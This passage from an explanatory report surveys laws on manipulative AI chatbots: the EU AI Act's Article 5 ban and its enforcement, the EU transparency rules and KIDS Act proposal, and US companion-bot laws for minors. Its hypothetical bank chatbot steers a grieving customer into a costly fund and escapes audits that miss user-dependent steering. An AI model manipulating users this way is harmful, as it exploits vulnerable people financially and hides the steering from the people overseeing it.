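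Audits are much less likely to reveal steering that depends on who the user is. A new account opened for an audit shows no savings, no history and no fear of poverty in old age, and the auditor may not be able to log in to a bank's chatbot at all. A monitor on the user's own screen, such as AI Watchdog, can check the real conversation, but only by reading private messages. The most thorough check would combine audits with access to the operator's system prompts, training data and test results. Only the operator or a public authority can arrange that access.

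European regulators have recently gained some of that access. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers apply to the models' developers, so they may not cover a steering instruction that a bank adds afterwards. Uuk (2026) describes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* an open letter to European leaders whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties still rest on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify those declarations.

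### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system when all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- Their aim or effect is "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
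- As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes "significant harm" to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) sets the same harm threshold for systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". The list does not include grief or loneliness, though Article 5(1)(a) could still apply to a chatbot that exploited them.

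The ban is broad in some ways. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that it can apply even if the company did not intend to manipulate anyone. It also covers people who recognise a technique but cannot resist it, so a company can't defend itself merely by showing that its customers recognised the technique. This fits the experiments in which people noticed a chatbot steering them and followed it anyway.

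The harm threshold narrows the ban considerably. The Commission's guidelines recognise financial, physical and psychological harm, and weigh factors such as severity, scale, the victim's vulnerability and whether the harm is reversible. Suppose Sara moves $20,000 into a fund that charges 1.8 per cent a year when a similar one charges 0.2 per cent. She pays an extra $320 a year. If 100,000 customers do the same, together they lose $32 million a year. The Act doesn't settle whether that is significant harm, because regulators have to judge each case on its facts. The examples in *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, are far more extreme, and include chatbots that promote self-harm and scams aimed at older people.

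Much ordinary steering probably falls outside the ban. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission does not regard personalised advertising as manipulative in itself. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that an emotional appeal is allowed if the system is open about it and gives accurate information. It is also unclear whether the ban covers political steering, since changing how someone votes may matter a great deal without causing harm that a regulator can identify. The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. Investigators may need the company's own data to show that link, because the effect on any single customer is hard to see.

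The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the first year, no authority had announced any action under Article 5. Enforcement depends heavily on national authorities, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026. Uuk reports that in November national representatives were still comparing their experience of applying the bans.

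The law remains in place despite talk of delay. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes amendments that took effect in July 2026. They postponed duties for high-risk systems but added prohibited practices to Article 5. One of the new bans, on AI tools that create intimate images of people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines that large could deter a bank if it thinks a regulator might discover a violation.

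The EU also introduced new transparency rules in August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes them as a way to reduce deception and manipulation. They should help people recognise fake images but will do less for someone talking to a chatbot, because an AI label alone made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

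### Companion chatbots and minors

Lawmakers have moved faster on chatbots that act as friends, especially to children. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares such laws in 12 American states. Most of these laws deal with telling users they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to users in crisis, and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

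California and New York have since gone further. California law requires companies to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The state's new rules also limit children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). New York's law bans 12 categories of unsafe features, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The European Commission has proposed the KIDS Act, which Roeingh (2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*) describes as a shift from regulating what AI tells children to regulating how it is designed to interact with them.

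| Law | Main duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companion-chatbot laws in 12 US states | Disclosure, protections for minors, crisis procedures | In force in New York, California and Hawaii; the other nine take effect in 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Determine users' ages or protect everyone as a minor | Signed on 10 September 2026 |
| New York, S9051B | No unsafe features for minors or users of unknown age | Signed on 28 October 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
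| EU KIDS Act | No simulated relationships likely to make minors emotionally dependent | Proposed on 17 September 2026; not yet law |

The European proposal would cover general-purpose chatbots as well as dedicated companions, which matters because a teenager can become attached to an ordinary assistant. But Roeingh asks how a company can test for dependency that develops only over time. In the four-week study by Kirk and colleagues, the effect of emotional conversations on reliance was still growing in the final week, so a test lasting an afternoon would miss much of it. A longer test on children would expose them to the harm it was meant to prevent. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, is concerned that the proposal overlaps with the EU's existing duties for online platforms and with a planned law on unfair design. Companies and regulators may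 struggle to tell which rules apply.

Age-based rules also require companies to find out how old their users are. New York will require chatbot providers to offer several ways to check age, including at least one that doesn't need a government ID, and to delete the data afterwards. Adults therefore give up some privacy to protect children, and a teenager who gets past the check loses the protection.

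Sara would gain little from the New York law. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) explains that the law exempts a chatbot offered only for customer service or information about a company's products, if it can't discuss anything else. A bank's chatbot could meet that description and still push a 16-year-old customer towards an expensive account. If the chatbot did fall under the law, the company could offer Sara the banned features once it had checked that she was an adult, even if she came to it the night after a funeral.
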